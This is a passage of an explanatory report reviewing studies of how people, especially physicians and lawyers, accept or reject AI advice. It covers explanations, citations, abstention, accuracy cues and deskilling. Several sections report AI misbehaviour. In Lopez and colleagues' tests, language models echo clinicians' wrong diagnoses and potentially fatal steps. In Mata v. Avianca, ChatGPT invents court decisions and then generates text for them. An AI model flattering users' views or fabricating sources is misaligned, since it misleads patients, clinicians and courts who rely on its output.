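
Physicians with equal or dynamic responsibility agreed with the AI more and revised more diagnoses than those with full responsibility or those in the control group. Those with full responsibility did about as well as the control group, perhaps because physicians assume they are fully responsible unless told otherwise. If so, doctors in ordinary practice already discount advice partly because they will have to answer for the outcome.

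Although physicians revised more often, their accuracy rose significantly only with dynamic responsibility. With equal responsibility, it was lower than in the control group, though that difference could be chance (p = .07). Reducing physicians' responsibility may therefore make them accept more advice without making them better at choosing which advice to accept. The groups were small, and Liu and Wu do not report how often the AI was right, so the experiment can't show how much good advice physicians had been rejecting.

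The law does little to encourage doctors to defer to AI. According to the medical reference service epocrates, Emanuel and colleagues argued in JAMA in August 2026 that AI alone may soon provide better care than doctors working alone or with AI at five basic cognitive tasks. But regulation and liability rules are still based on human supervision. A doctor who expects to be blamed for the AI's mistakes has a reason to check its advice, but not to prefer her own diagnosis after checking. She may also be held responsible if she rejects correct advice.

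An expert has a better reason to overrule an accurate system when they have information it lacks. Adam Hart knew about his patient's dialysis catheter, and the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment benefited from the clinical history. But this can't explain most of the losses described here, because the endoscopists had the same videos as the AI, the quiz teams had the same questions as their AIs, and the doctors pasted each written case into the AI. Mistakes in these experiments also couldn't have harmed any patient, so at most the experts brought cautious habits from work, where caution is more justified.

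Another reason for caution is not knowing how good the system is. The endoscopists had little experience of AI-assisted endoscopy and no long record to judge this program by. Wu and colleagues found that following a system's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% of cases for the best system and 24.6% for the worst. A doctor who doesn't know how good her system is can reasonably give its advice less weight than its accuracy would justify. But doing nothing for the patient could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so ignoring an AI is safe only if the doctor has a good plan of her own.

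Overconfidence fits more of the results. In the endoscopy study, experts were more confident than non-experts whether or not they were right, and they mostly kept their own diagnoses when they disagreed with the AI, even though the AI was usually right in those cases. The proportion of opportunities that quiz teams missed was about 15 times as high when they felt confident as when they were unsure. Confidence alone doesn't prove overconfidence, since confident experts are often right. They go wrong when they treat their confidence as conclusive, even though disagreement with an accurate adviser is evidence that they may be mistaken this time.

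These experiments probably overstate how much experts lose by discounting advice at work, where they can examine the patient and will face the consequences of their decision. But the experiments also removed most of the good reasons for caution, and the experts still discounted the advice. A hospital that wants to know whether its specialists are right to overrule an AI would have to record their first judgement, the AI's advice, their reason for rejecting it and what happened to the patient.

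## Trials of explanations, citations, abstention and training

Novices tend to accept too much wrong advice, and experts often reject too much correct advice. Designers have tried to correct both mistakes by making AI systems explain their answers, cite sources or decline to answer some questions. Others have changed the procedure, for example by making people answer before they see the advice.

A remedy improves people's judgement only if it widens the gap between how often they accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. Higher scores alone don't show this, since people can also score higher by simply accepting more advice from a fairly accurate AI. An experiment has to include both right and wrong advice and measure how often people accept each, and many do not.

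### Explanations

In an experiment by Mishra and colleagues, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1 gave a verdict on each car, based on photographs and specifications, and the researchers chose the cars so that its verdict was correct for 75% of them. Some participants also saw a written explanation. Some saw two further verdicts from the model, one based on the photographs alone and the other on the specifications alone.

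| Shown with the AI's verdict | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | Final judgement right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% | 56% | 61.8% |
| Separate verdicts | 72% | 64% | 63.1% |
| Explanation | 72% | 60% | 63.9% |
| Both | 77% | 65% | 66.9% |

People who saw both additions accepted correct advice about 10 percentage points more often than people who saw neither, and wrong advice about 8 points more often. Their scores were five points higher because three-quarters of the advice was correct. If the AI had been correct less than about 47% of the time, the same change in behaviour would have lowered their scores. All four groups would have scored 75% by accepting all the advice.

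Mishra and colleagues had expected that showing separate verdicts for the photographs and the specifications would make people suspicious when the two differed. Instead, people took agreement as confirmation and did not react to disagreement. Agreement was not a sign of accuracy in this experiment, because the researchers had made the AI equally accurate whether or not the verdicts agreed. But the participants did not know this, and outside the experiment agreement is usually some evidence that the AI is right.

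Other experiments on explanations have had mixed results. Schemmer and colleagues compiled ten comparisons from five earlier studies. Explanations improved reliance in three comparisons, worsened it in three and made no difference in four. Even one type of explanation, which highlights the parts of a case that most influenced the AI, had all three results.

Schemmer and colleagues then tested this type of explanation on 200 people trying to spot fake hotel reviews. According to Mishra and colleagues, the explanations led people to follow correct advice more often without making them override wrong advice less often. Participants' judgement of the advice therefore improved. Haduong and Smith (2024) gave crowdworkers the same kind of task in *Raising the Stakes*, but found that explanations made them rely too much on the AI.

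An explanation may be more useful if it points to something the reader can check. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, with 222 physicians and patients from their earlier experiment on chest X-rays. Some suggested diagnoses came with a mark on the X-ray showing where the disease was visible. The marks improved the accuracy of physicians in internal and emergency medicine by 5.66%. Radiologists improved by 3.41%, which was not statistically significant.

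These two gains are too similar to establish that non-specialists benefit more. Also, all the advice was correct, so the marks would have raised accuracy even if they had only made the advice more persuasive, and a mark in the wrong place might persuade a physician just as well.

Jabbour and colleagues tested explanations of bad AI advice in an experiment with 457 hospital clinicians, who had to determine why patients were struggling to breathe. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. The explanations were images that highlighted what the model had used.

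| | Change in accuracy, without explanation | Change in accuracy, with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are measured from the clinicians' unaided accuracy of 73.0%. Explanations reduced the harm from biased predictions by about two percentage points. That reduction could easily be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a benefit of up to seven points.

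These explanations should have exposed the bias. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that they highlighted plainly irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Any clinician knows that low bone density does not cause pneumonia. Perhaps the clinicians didn't look closely at the highlighting, or didn't realise that it meant the prediction was worthless. In the second case, they lacked AI literacy rather than medical knowledge.

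### Citations

A citation lets the reader compare an answer with its source. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested whether this helps physicians. They used CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, then answers from the passages it finds and cites them.

The 46 participants, all physicians in dermatology, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing CORA's answer and the cited passages. They had to rate whether each passage supported CORA's answer before they could keep or change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Only one participant did worse with CORA than without it.

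Because the physicians answered first, Chanda and colleagues could calculate RAIR, the share of cases in which people switch to correct advice, and RSR, the share in which they resist wrong advice. Both were about 64%, but they depended heavily on whether the physician thought at least one passage supported CORA's answer.

| | A passage seemed to support CORA | No passage seemed to support CORA |
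|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians gave up a right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a passage seemed to support a wrong one. Chanda and colleagues warn that a passage about the right disease or drug can make an answer look proven when it isn't. They suggest testing systems that require an explicit check before anyone revises an answer. But these physicians had already made an explicit check by rating every passage, and that did not prevent these errors.

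The figures for wrong advice are imprecise because they come from few decisions. The confidence interval for the 34.8% runs from 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues also did not assign good and bad citations at random, so the passages may not have caused the change of mind. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those it had already convinced may have rated them more generously.

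However, physicians had good reason to be more willing to switch to CORA's answer after finding support for it in the citations. When either CORA or the physician was right, but not both, CORA was right in 121 of 144 cases (84%) where the physician saw support and in 50 of 75 (67%) where the physician saw none.

Rejecting good advice was still the more common mistake. Physicians abandoned 17 right answers when CORA was wrong, but they failed to adopt CORA's answer in 61 cases where it was right and they were wrong. On the questions that three physicians had rated, CORA was right about 87.5% of the time, so accepting all its answers would probably have beaten the physicians' 82.6%. Following wrong advice could nevertheless do more harm in practice if those mistakes were more serious.

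None of this shows how much the citations helped, because no group saw CORA's answers without them. Some of the improvement may also have come from thinking about each question again.

### An AI that sometimes stays silent

An AI can also withhold advice when it is likely to be wrong, which researchers call abstention. Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. If it abstains on 15 of them, including 10 it would have got wrong, it gets 75 of the remaining 85 right, or 88%. Its users then have 10 errors to catch instead of 20, but they must answer 15 questions alone, including five that the AI would have got right.

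People may also react to the abstention itself. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski and colleagues gave 455 people eight personal finance decisions, each with two good options and several bad ones. For about half the participants, the AI advised on every decision. For the others, it displayed "No advice available" on two decisions chosen at random from the third to the sixth. Everyone then got the same kind of advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation.

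| | AI always advised | AI sometimes stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skill highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

When the AI abstained, self-rated experts became more willing to accept later advice. Other participants became less willing, but the drop was not statistically significant. The difference between the groups depended on perceived rather than actual skill. It disappeared when the researchers replaced self-ratings with the accuracy of people's first answers, though accuracy on a few questions is a rough measure of skill.

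Abstention seems to have prevented a decline in experts' acceptance of AI advice rather than increased it. Among self-rated experts whose first answer was wrong, acceptance fell from 56.7% to 41.4% during the session when the AI always gave advice, and went from 60.6% to 67.2% when it sometimes abstained.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to cognitive burden, the effort of repeatedly weighing the AI's recommendation against one's own opinion. People who are confident in their opinion have to resolve a conflict each time the AI disagrees, so they have less to do when it gives no advice. People who find the decisions hard don't benefit in this way, because without advice they have to do all the work themselves. In a questionnaire afterwards, self-rated experts reported a burden of 2.14 out of 5 with the AI that sometimes withheld advice and 2.64 with the one that always gave it. The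 others reported 2.81 with both.

Burden can explain only a small part of the result. In the researchers' analysis, it accounts for about 2.3 of the 15 percentage points by which acceptance rose among self-rated experts. The researchers also assumed that any other effect of silence would be the same for both groups, so their analysis could not detect another cause specific to experts.

Irritation is a possible cause, but the researchers found no evidence for it. An expert might well tire of an adviser that questions good answers, and on two decisions where the silent AI gave no advice, the other AI recommended whichever good option the participant had not chosen. However, experts who had met more disagreement were no less likely to accept advice later.

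The experiment can't show whether abstention helps people recognise bad advice, because the AI never gave bad advice. The AI also abstained at random, whereas a useful system would abstain when its confidence was low. The advice it did give would then be better, so people would be justified in accepting it more often. A designer would still have to consider novices, who might become less willing to accept advice they need.

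### Answering first

An AI's suggestion can influence how a person looks at a case, so several researchers have tried delaying it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared ordinary explanations with three designs meant to make people think. One made people answer before they saw the advice, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only on request. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. Mishra and colleagues describe the trade-off as less overreliance in exchange for more effort.

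*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes research in which both laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI if they saw its recommendation before making their own judgement. The effect on physicians was particularly strong when the AI also gave an explanation.

Deferring more to an AI is not always a mistake. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first did at least as well as those who answered first. The AI was very accurate, so doctors had little to gain from forming their own judgment before seeing its analysis. Answering first should help most when the AI is often wrong and the person often knows better.

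### Raising the stakes

People might take more care if mistakes cost them money. Haduong and Smith analysed answers from 85 crowdworkers who each judged 16 hotel reviews, first alone and then with AI advice that was wrong about half the time. Some workers got a fixed payment. Others could earn a bonus of up to $2 on the high-stakes reviews, losing 80 cents per mistake, and up to $1 on the low-stakes reviews, losing 10 cents per mistake.

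Workers adopted more correct advice with high stakes than with fixed pay (p = .008) and resisted wrong advice about as often as with fixed pay (p = .995). With low stakes, they resisted wrong advice less often than with fixed pay. Haduong and Smith conclude that higher stakes help people discount poor advice, but this holds only relative to the low-stakes reviews. The effects were also very small. Accuracy was 48% with fixed pay and 49% with the bonus, both close to chance.

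Payment had a far larger effect in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, where people also learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. Haduong and Smith gave no such feedback. The puzzles were also easier to check than the reviews, since people are generally poor at telling fake reviews from genuine ones. Payment can make people try harder, but that helps only if they can find the error.

### Accuracy cues and training

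Another remedy is to tell people how accurate the AI is, both overall and on the case in front of them. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial of 72 physicians who had training in AI. The physicians worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations.

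In a trial by Qazi and colleagues, a control group of physicians saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a score and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The score was the average of ratings from three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

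The traffic light is more promising because it varies from case to case. A physician can use a benchmark score to judge how much to trust ChatGPT overall, but not to identify which three recommendations to reject. The trial can't separate the effects of the two cues because the same physicians received both. The average score over all six cases also can't show whether physicians became better at telling right advice from wrong. Half the recommendations contained errors, so a cue that made physicians more suspicious of every recommendation could also have raised their scores.

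The planted errors may have made the traffic light look more useful than it would be in a hospital. Other models can probably detect an error that a researcher inserted into ChatGPT's answer, but they may miss more of ChatGPT's own errors if they tend to make the same ones.

The result also suggests that other remedies can help physicians who already have AI training, since all 72 had it and the cues still helped. Planted errors also misled the trained physicians in Qazi and colleagues' earlier trial, which NEJM Clinician summarises. To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to assign it at random and then give everyone a mixture of right and wrong advice.

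### Telling the AI what you think

Having doctors answer first works as a safeguard only if the AI isn't given their answers. In Everett and colleagues' trial, an AI that was given them often repeated the doctor's diagnoses. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It tested eight models in 21 versions, which differed in how much the model reasoned before answering.

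Each model first listed possible diagnoses from the case alone. It then got the same case with a clinician's list of diagnoses and next steps, and an instruction to do its own analysis. When the clinician's list included the correct diagnosis, the models listed it an average of 20.4 percentage points more often. When the clinician's list left it out, they listed it an average of 5.4 points less often.

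The 20-point gain exaggerates the benefit of working with an expert, because a model that copies the right diagnosis from a doctor's list becomes more accurate without giving her new information. The 5-point loss is more worrying, because the doctor then needs the AI to mention what she has missed. The loss also varied widely. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning lost nothing. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points without reasoning and between 1.7 and 4.4 at its higher reasoning settings.

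Models also repeated dangerous suggestions. Lopez and colleagues added next steps that an inexperienced clinician might propose and had experts rate how much harm each could do. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps that could have led to a patient's death, and Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning repeated 11%.

The quality of an AI's advice can therefore depend on the expertise of the person asking. A novice who suggests the wrong diagnosis may get worse advice than an expert would, and is also less able to recognise that the advice is flawed.

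Simple measures can reduce the problem. Lopez and colleagues found that telling GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash that the clinician was uncertain restored their lost accuracy while keeping the benefit of correct suggestions. They also ran each model 20 times on the same case and kept only the next steps that appeared in more than half the runs. This cut the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3% on average. A doctor without access to such tools can ask for the AI's opinion before giving her own.

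### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe how their models should behave. In the 2025 editions of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI asks its models to express uncertainty where it matters to the user. It ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks them to convey neither more nor less confidence than they have. It accepts people relying on AI for things they can't check, as they rely on a doctor or an encyclopedia, provided their trust responds to how reliable the source is.

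Some evidence suggests that expressing uncertainty helps. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which a language model's first-person expressions of uncertainty reduced overreliance when people were looking up information. Qazi and colleagues' traffic light also helped physicians, although it came from other models rather than from ChatGPT's own wording. But a model that hedged every answer would not help users decide which ones to reject.

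OpenAI prefers no answer to a wrong one, which is sensible if users can find the answer elsewhere. But Wolczynski and colleagues' results suggest that declining to answer may affect confident and unconfident users differently. Ranking answers one at a time also does not account for how people will treat the next answer.

Anthropic's condition that trust should respond to reliability is harder to meet. In the used-car experiment, explanations made people trust right and wrong verdicts alike, and clinicians followed biased predictions even when the explanation revealed the bias. An honest model can provide evidence that its answer is weak, but users also have to notice that evidence and understand it.

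Both companies also ask their models not to agree with users just to please them. In Lopez and colleagues' tests, 14 of the 21 model versions became significantly less accurate when given a misleading opinion, although the researchers had told them to do their own analysis. Most of the other seven were set to reason for longer.

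## Observation of AI use at work

In most of the experiments, people had time to consider each piece of advice, and much of it was wrong. At work, errors are usually rarer and people are busier. They may also never find out whether they were right to follow the advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* notes that physicians often don't learn how their diagnoses turned out, and that financial advisers may wait months or years to see the results of an investment. Payment and immediate feedback helped Shaw and Nave's participants reject wrong answers, but few workplaces can give feedback that quickly.

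Researchers who observe people at work can see how they use AI there, but they usually don't control the advice the AI gives and often don't know which advice was right.

### Three radiology departments

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, spent ten months watching 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital make more than 1,000 diagnoses, some of them without AI. One department used an AI tool to look for lung cancer, another used one to look for breast cancer, and a third used one to estimate the age of a child's bones, which helps doctors decide whether a child who is growing slowly needs hormone treatment.

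In all three departments, the radiologists made their own judgement before they looked at the AI's result. The two differed in most cases, and none of the tools gave reasons for its results. The lung radiologists regularly changed their diagnosis after seeing the AI's result, but the others rarely did.

| Diagnosis | What the radiologist could check | Usual response to a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
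| Lung cancer | A CT scan made up of many thin slices, and earlier scans | Examined the marked spot closely, then accepted or rejected it |
| Breast cancer | Mammograms, earlier mammograms and sometimes ultrasound | Glanced at the marked spot and kept her own judgement |
| Bone age | One X-ray of the hand and a textbook of standard images | Looked at the same images again and kept her own estimate |

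The lung radiologists could investigate a result they didn't understand. When the tool circled a spot they had not noticed, they zoomed in, changed the contrast and scrolled through the neighbouring slices. A blood vessel continues from one slice to the next, while a nodule, a small lump that may be cancer, ends abruptly. They also looked for the spot on earlier scans, because a nodule that has not grown in five years is probably harmless. The tool marked three spots that one radiologist had missed. After examining them, he rejected one and added the other two to his report.

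Lebovitz and colleagues call this interrogating the AI, although the radiologists were examining the scan. They didn't know why the tool had marked a spot, but they knew enough about lungs to work out what the spot was. Domain expertise could therefore make up for a lack of AI literacy if there was more evidence to look at.

The bone-age radiologists had little more to look at. Their textbook had one standard image for each year of age, but the tool gave results such as 11 years and 8 months. One radiologist put a boy's bone age at 8 or 9, and the tool put it close to 10. She went back to the X-ray and the book, found nothing new and kept her estimate.

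The breast radiologists had more evidence but less time. Each saw over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each. The tool marked exact locations, which should have made its advice easy to inspect. But the radiologists complained that it kept marking scars and harmless calcium deposits, and one said that evaluating its results was not worth her time. Marking a location evidently isn't enough if the radiologist has no time to inspect it or expects to find nothing there.

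A lack of expertise can't explain the difference, since all the radiologists were specialists in the images they were reading. Their attitudes to AI were also similar. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that the difference depended on how far the tool reduced the radiologists' uncertainty, how much time they had and how rich their images were. The study can't show which of these factors mattered most, because it covered only three departments, which differed in all of them.

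The study also cannot show who was right, because the researchers had no long-term information about the patients' health. The breast radiologists may have been sensible to ignore most of the marks, as they had often examined those areas already. But they very probably ignored some correct results too. In published tests, the tool had found cancers about as often as radiologists did. In one case, a radiologist called a patient back because of a spot the tool had not marked, and a colleague who saw the new images judged it benign. Following the tool would apparently have spared that patient a second visit.

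Ignoring the bone-age tool may have made less difference than the disagreements suggest. In published tests, the tool and radiologists agreed in over 95% of cases on whether a child's bone age was normal. At the hospital, its estimate differed noticeably from the radiologists' about two-thirds of the time, but two different ages can both fall within the normal range.

The lung radiologists felt more certain after checking the AI's results, but that doesn't prove they were more accurate. Their method also took extra time, even on simple cases. Lebovitz and colleagues warn that managers who buy AI to speed up work may pressure staff to skip the checking that makes it useful.

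### Court filings with invented citations

The best-documented cases of the opposite mistake come from lawyers, who have filed documents citing court decisions that an AI made up. A quick search would have shown that the decisions didn't exist.

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, which Magnus recounts. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the claim, arguing that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT for decisions that would help him answer this argument, and it invented several. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief and filed it in March 2023 without checking the citations.

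Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find several of the decisions. In April, Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered LoDuca to produce copies. Schwartz went back to ChatGPT, which generated text for the missing decisions, and LoDuca filed it. The lawyers explained where the decisions had come from only after Castel threatened to punish them. In June he fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, quotes his finding that they had acted in bad faith through "acts of conscious avoidance" and misleading statements.

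Schwartz and LoDuca could have discovered the mistake before they filed the brief, when Avianca's lawyers objected, or when the judge asked for copies of the cases. They didn't need special knowledge of aviation law to do so. Avianca's lawyers had noticed the problem simply by trying to look up the cases.

The failure was therefore mainly one of effort, although Schwartz also lacked AI literacy. He told the court he hadn't realised that ChatGPT could invent cases. Few lawyers can make that excuse now. Pfefferkorn, in *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, points out that lawyers still file invented citations despite court orders about AI, formal ethics opinions and training courses. Lawyers also need to check the output of software made for them. Roughly a third of the American lawyers' cases in which Vaquill found a named AI tool involved a product sold to the legal profession.

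Even judges have issued orders with invented citations. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a Mississippi federal judge's order that cited a nonexistent decision and statements from fictitious people. The court acknowledged that a law clerk had used an AI tool and that the draft should never have been issued. In October 2026, an appeals court took the case away from the judge.

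Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher in France, keeps the main public database of such cases. It contained 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800, or a little over a third. Most of the others involve people representing themselves. The lawyers' share is slightly higher in the United States, where Vaquill counted 587 cases involving lawyers among 1,492 entries in October, or 39%.

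The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes this largely to better AI models and tools, and he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. If he is right about the cause, lawyers may have fewer invented citations to miss, so the fall is no evidence that they have started checking more carefully.

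The database can't show how often lawyers accept an AI's mistakes. Charlotin includes only cases in which a court discussed the problem, and notes that the total number of fake citations must be larger. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers have prepared with AI, so the count doesn't give an error rate. The database also omits lawyers who found an invented citation and removed it before filing.

Some errors are also much more likely to reach the database than others. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* describes an analysis of 3,609 errors in such cases, of which 53% were invented citations, 26% misdescriptions of real cases and 20% false quotations. Invented citations may be so common in the data partly because an opposing lawyer can easily prove one by searching for the case and failing to find it.

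Hicks describes errors that are harder to detect. An AI may rely on a real decision that a higher court has since overturned, the legal equivalent of the outdated sepsis guideline. It may also concede a point unnecessarily, which only a lawyer who knows the client and the case is likely to notice. Court records therefore mostly show failures of effort. Failures of knowledge probably occur too, but a lawyer who doesn't know enough to spot a weak argument will file it, and it will look like ordinary legal writing.

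The radiology study has a similar gap. Lebovitz and colleagues saw the radiologists ignore advice, but without patients' outcomes they could not count the errors the radiologists accepted. Observation at work can show that experts ignore AI advice and that they accept false advice, but not how often they accept errors that nobody notices.

### Business advice in Kenya

A field experiment can measure how advice affects real results without anyone judging whether each piece of advice was right. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2023) ran a five-month experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, described in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. They randomly assigned some owners to receive an AI adviser, based on GPT-4, that answered questions through WhatsApp. The rest got a standard business guide.

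On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on revenue and profits. But owners whose businesses had been doing well before the experiment did about 15% better with the adviser, and owners whose businesses had been doing badly did about 8% worse.

Otis and colleagues propose that the two groups of owners followed different advice. The adviser gave both groups plenty of suggestions. The weaker owners tended to adopt generic ones, such as cutting prices and advertising more, while the stronger owners chose suggestions that suited their own business.

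An invented example shows how reasonable-sounding advice can do harm. A baker sells 100 loaves a day for $1.00 each. Each loaf costs her 80 cents to make, so she earns $20 a day. A chatbot suggests cutting the price by 10% to attract customers. She would then earn only 10 cents a loaf and have to sell 200 loaves to earn the same $20. If she sold 130, her profit would fall to $13. A baker who knows her costs and her customers can see that the price cut is a bad idea, but one who doesn't might see her queue grow and think the advice was working.

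Because Otis and colleagues assigned the adviser at random, they have good evidence that it affected the two groups differently. Their evidence for why is weaker, because they did not randomly assign owners to follow generic or specific advice, and the stronger owners may also have had more money to act on good suggestions. In an earlier version of the paper, they instead attributed the difference to the weaker owners asking for help with harder problems.

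The experiment also measured business performance, not the owner's knowledge, and a knowledgeable owner can have a struggling business because of a bad location. Still, the result fits the idea that people need some knowledge of a subject to benefit from a long list of suggestions about it. It also shows that averages can mislead, because an adviser that seems harmless overall may be hurting the people who most need help.

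### Whether using AI erodes the skill to check it

People learn to judge advice partly by doing the work themselves. If an AI does more of the work, experts might lose some of their skill and beginners might never acquire it. Both would then be worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

The best-known evidence about experts comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI helps doctors find adenomas while they are using it. In one randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients when they used AI and in 40.4% when they did not.

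Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland performed without AI after becoming used to it. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI.

A fall of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance alone, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6 to 10.5 points. But comparing one period with another can't establish that AI caused the fall. The patients may have differed, and detection rates vary greatly between groups of patients. In the two colonoscopy trials that Sánchez describes in detail, the rates without AI were 40.4% and 20.3%. The doctors' workload also changed. The study covers 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, including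 those with AI, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. To rule out such explanations, the researchers would have needed a comparison with similar centres that did not introduce AI.

Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may not have lost any knowledge, since three months is a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may instead have got used to waiting for the AI's prompts and searched less carefully without them. This would be closer to automation bias that persists after the AI is switched off. A doctor could probably regain the habit of searching much faster than she could relearn a skill, but nobody measured whether the detection rate recovered.

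Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, instead tested learners in a randomised trial at Anthropic. The 52 participants, mostly junior software engineers, had used the programming language Python at least weekly for a year. They had to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant based on GPT-4o. The other half had only the documentation and web search, according to The Decoder. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio.

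The engineers who had the assistant scored about 50%, while those without it scored 65% to 67%, depending on the account. The difference was largest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing errors in code). Programmers need the same skill to check code written by an AI. On average, the assistant did not save a significant amount of time.

With 26 people in each group, the size of the effect is uncertain. Engineer's Codex puts the gap at 4.15 points out of 27, or 0.738 standard deviations. These figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 7 points, so the true effect could be anything from slight to severe.

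The engineers' scores also varied with how they used the assistant. Those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40% (InfoQ, 2026). The engineers chose how to use the assistant, so the difference is not enough to conclude that programmers should ask for explanations rather than code. Those who asked conceptual questions may have been more curious or more able, and might have scored well without any AI.

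In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke questions whether the trial proves that AI makes programmers slower and dumber, as some people concluded. It doesn't support the first claim, because the engineers with AI were slightly faster on average, though not significantly so. The second claim is too strong, because the researchers asked the engineers to finish quickly and then tested them straight away on one unfamiliar library, Trio. Those without AI had to read the documentation and write the code themselves, so they got more practice with the quiz material. An engineer whose colleague wrote the code for her might have learned just as little. The trial also can't show whether the gap in quiz scores would have closed after a few weeks of using Trio at work.

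The two studies address different risks, because the colonoscopy study concerns experts who already have a skill and the programming trial concerns people acquiring one. The trial has the stronger design, but it lasted a single session, so it can't show how AI use affects expertise over several years.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers a longer period, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for practising competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. The researchers looked for a pattern in each person's practice that suggested AI use. A stronger pattern was associated with slower growth in skill among most users, but not among those who had been on teams for two leading programming contests.

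The researchers suggest that the contests, which don't allow AI, select people who use AI to support their practice rather than replace it. That is plausible, but the data are also consistent with AI having little effect on anyone's skill. People may turn to AI because they are already struggling to improve, and those with enough talent to reach a leading contest may improve however they practise.

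*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that data on AI use at work show what people produce with AI, but not what they have learned to do without it. Employers can't tell from their own records whether a programmer understands her code, because one who doesn't may submit the same program. Researchers can test for this in controlled studies, but only on a small scale. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale.

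A health service introducing AI could get better evidence by choosing at random which clinics receive the system first, then having doctors at all the clinics do some examinations without it. If unaided detection fell only at the clinics with AI, changes in patients or workloads would be a much less likely explanation. Repeating the test after several weeks without AI would help show whether the doctors had lost a skill or only a habit.

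## Surveys and self-assessment

Researchers can watch only a few workplaces at a time, but they can survey hundreds of people in many jobs about how they use AI and whether they check its work. The answers depend on people knowing how carefully they check and how good they are at the task, and people often misjudge their own ability.

### What workers say about checking

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least weekly. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research, asked each person for three examples of tasks they had done with AI, and kept 936 examples. For each task, participants said whether they had thought critically. They also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in doing the task without AI, in the AI's ability to do it, and in their ability to evaluate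 the result.

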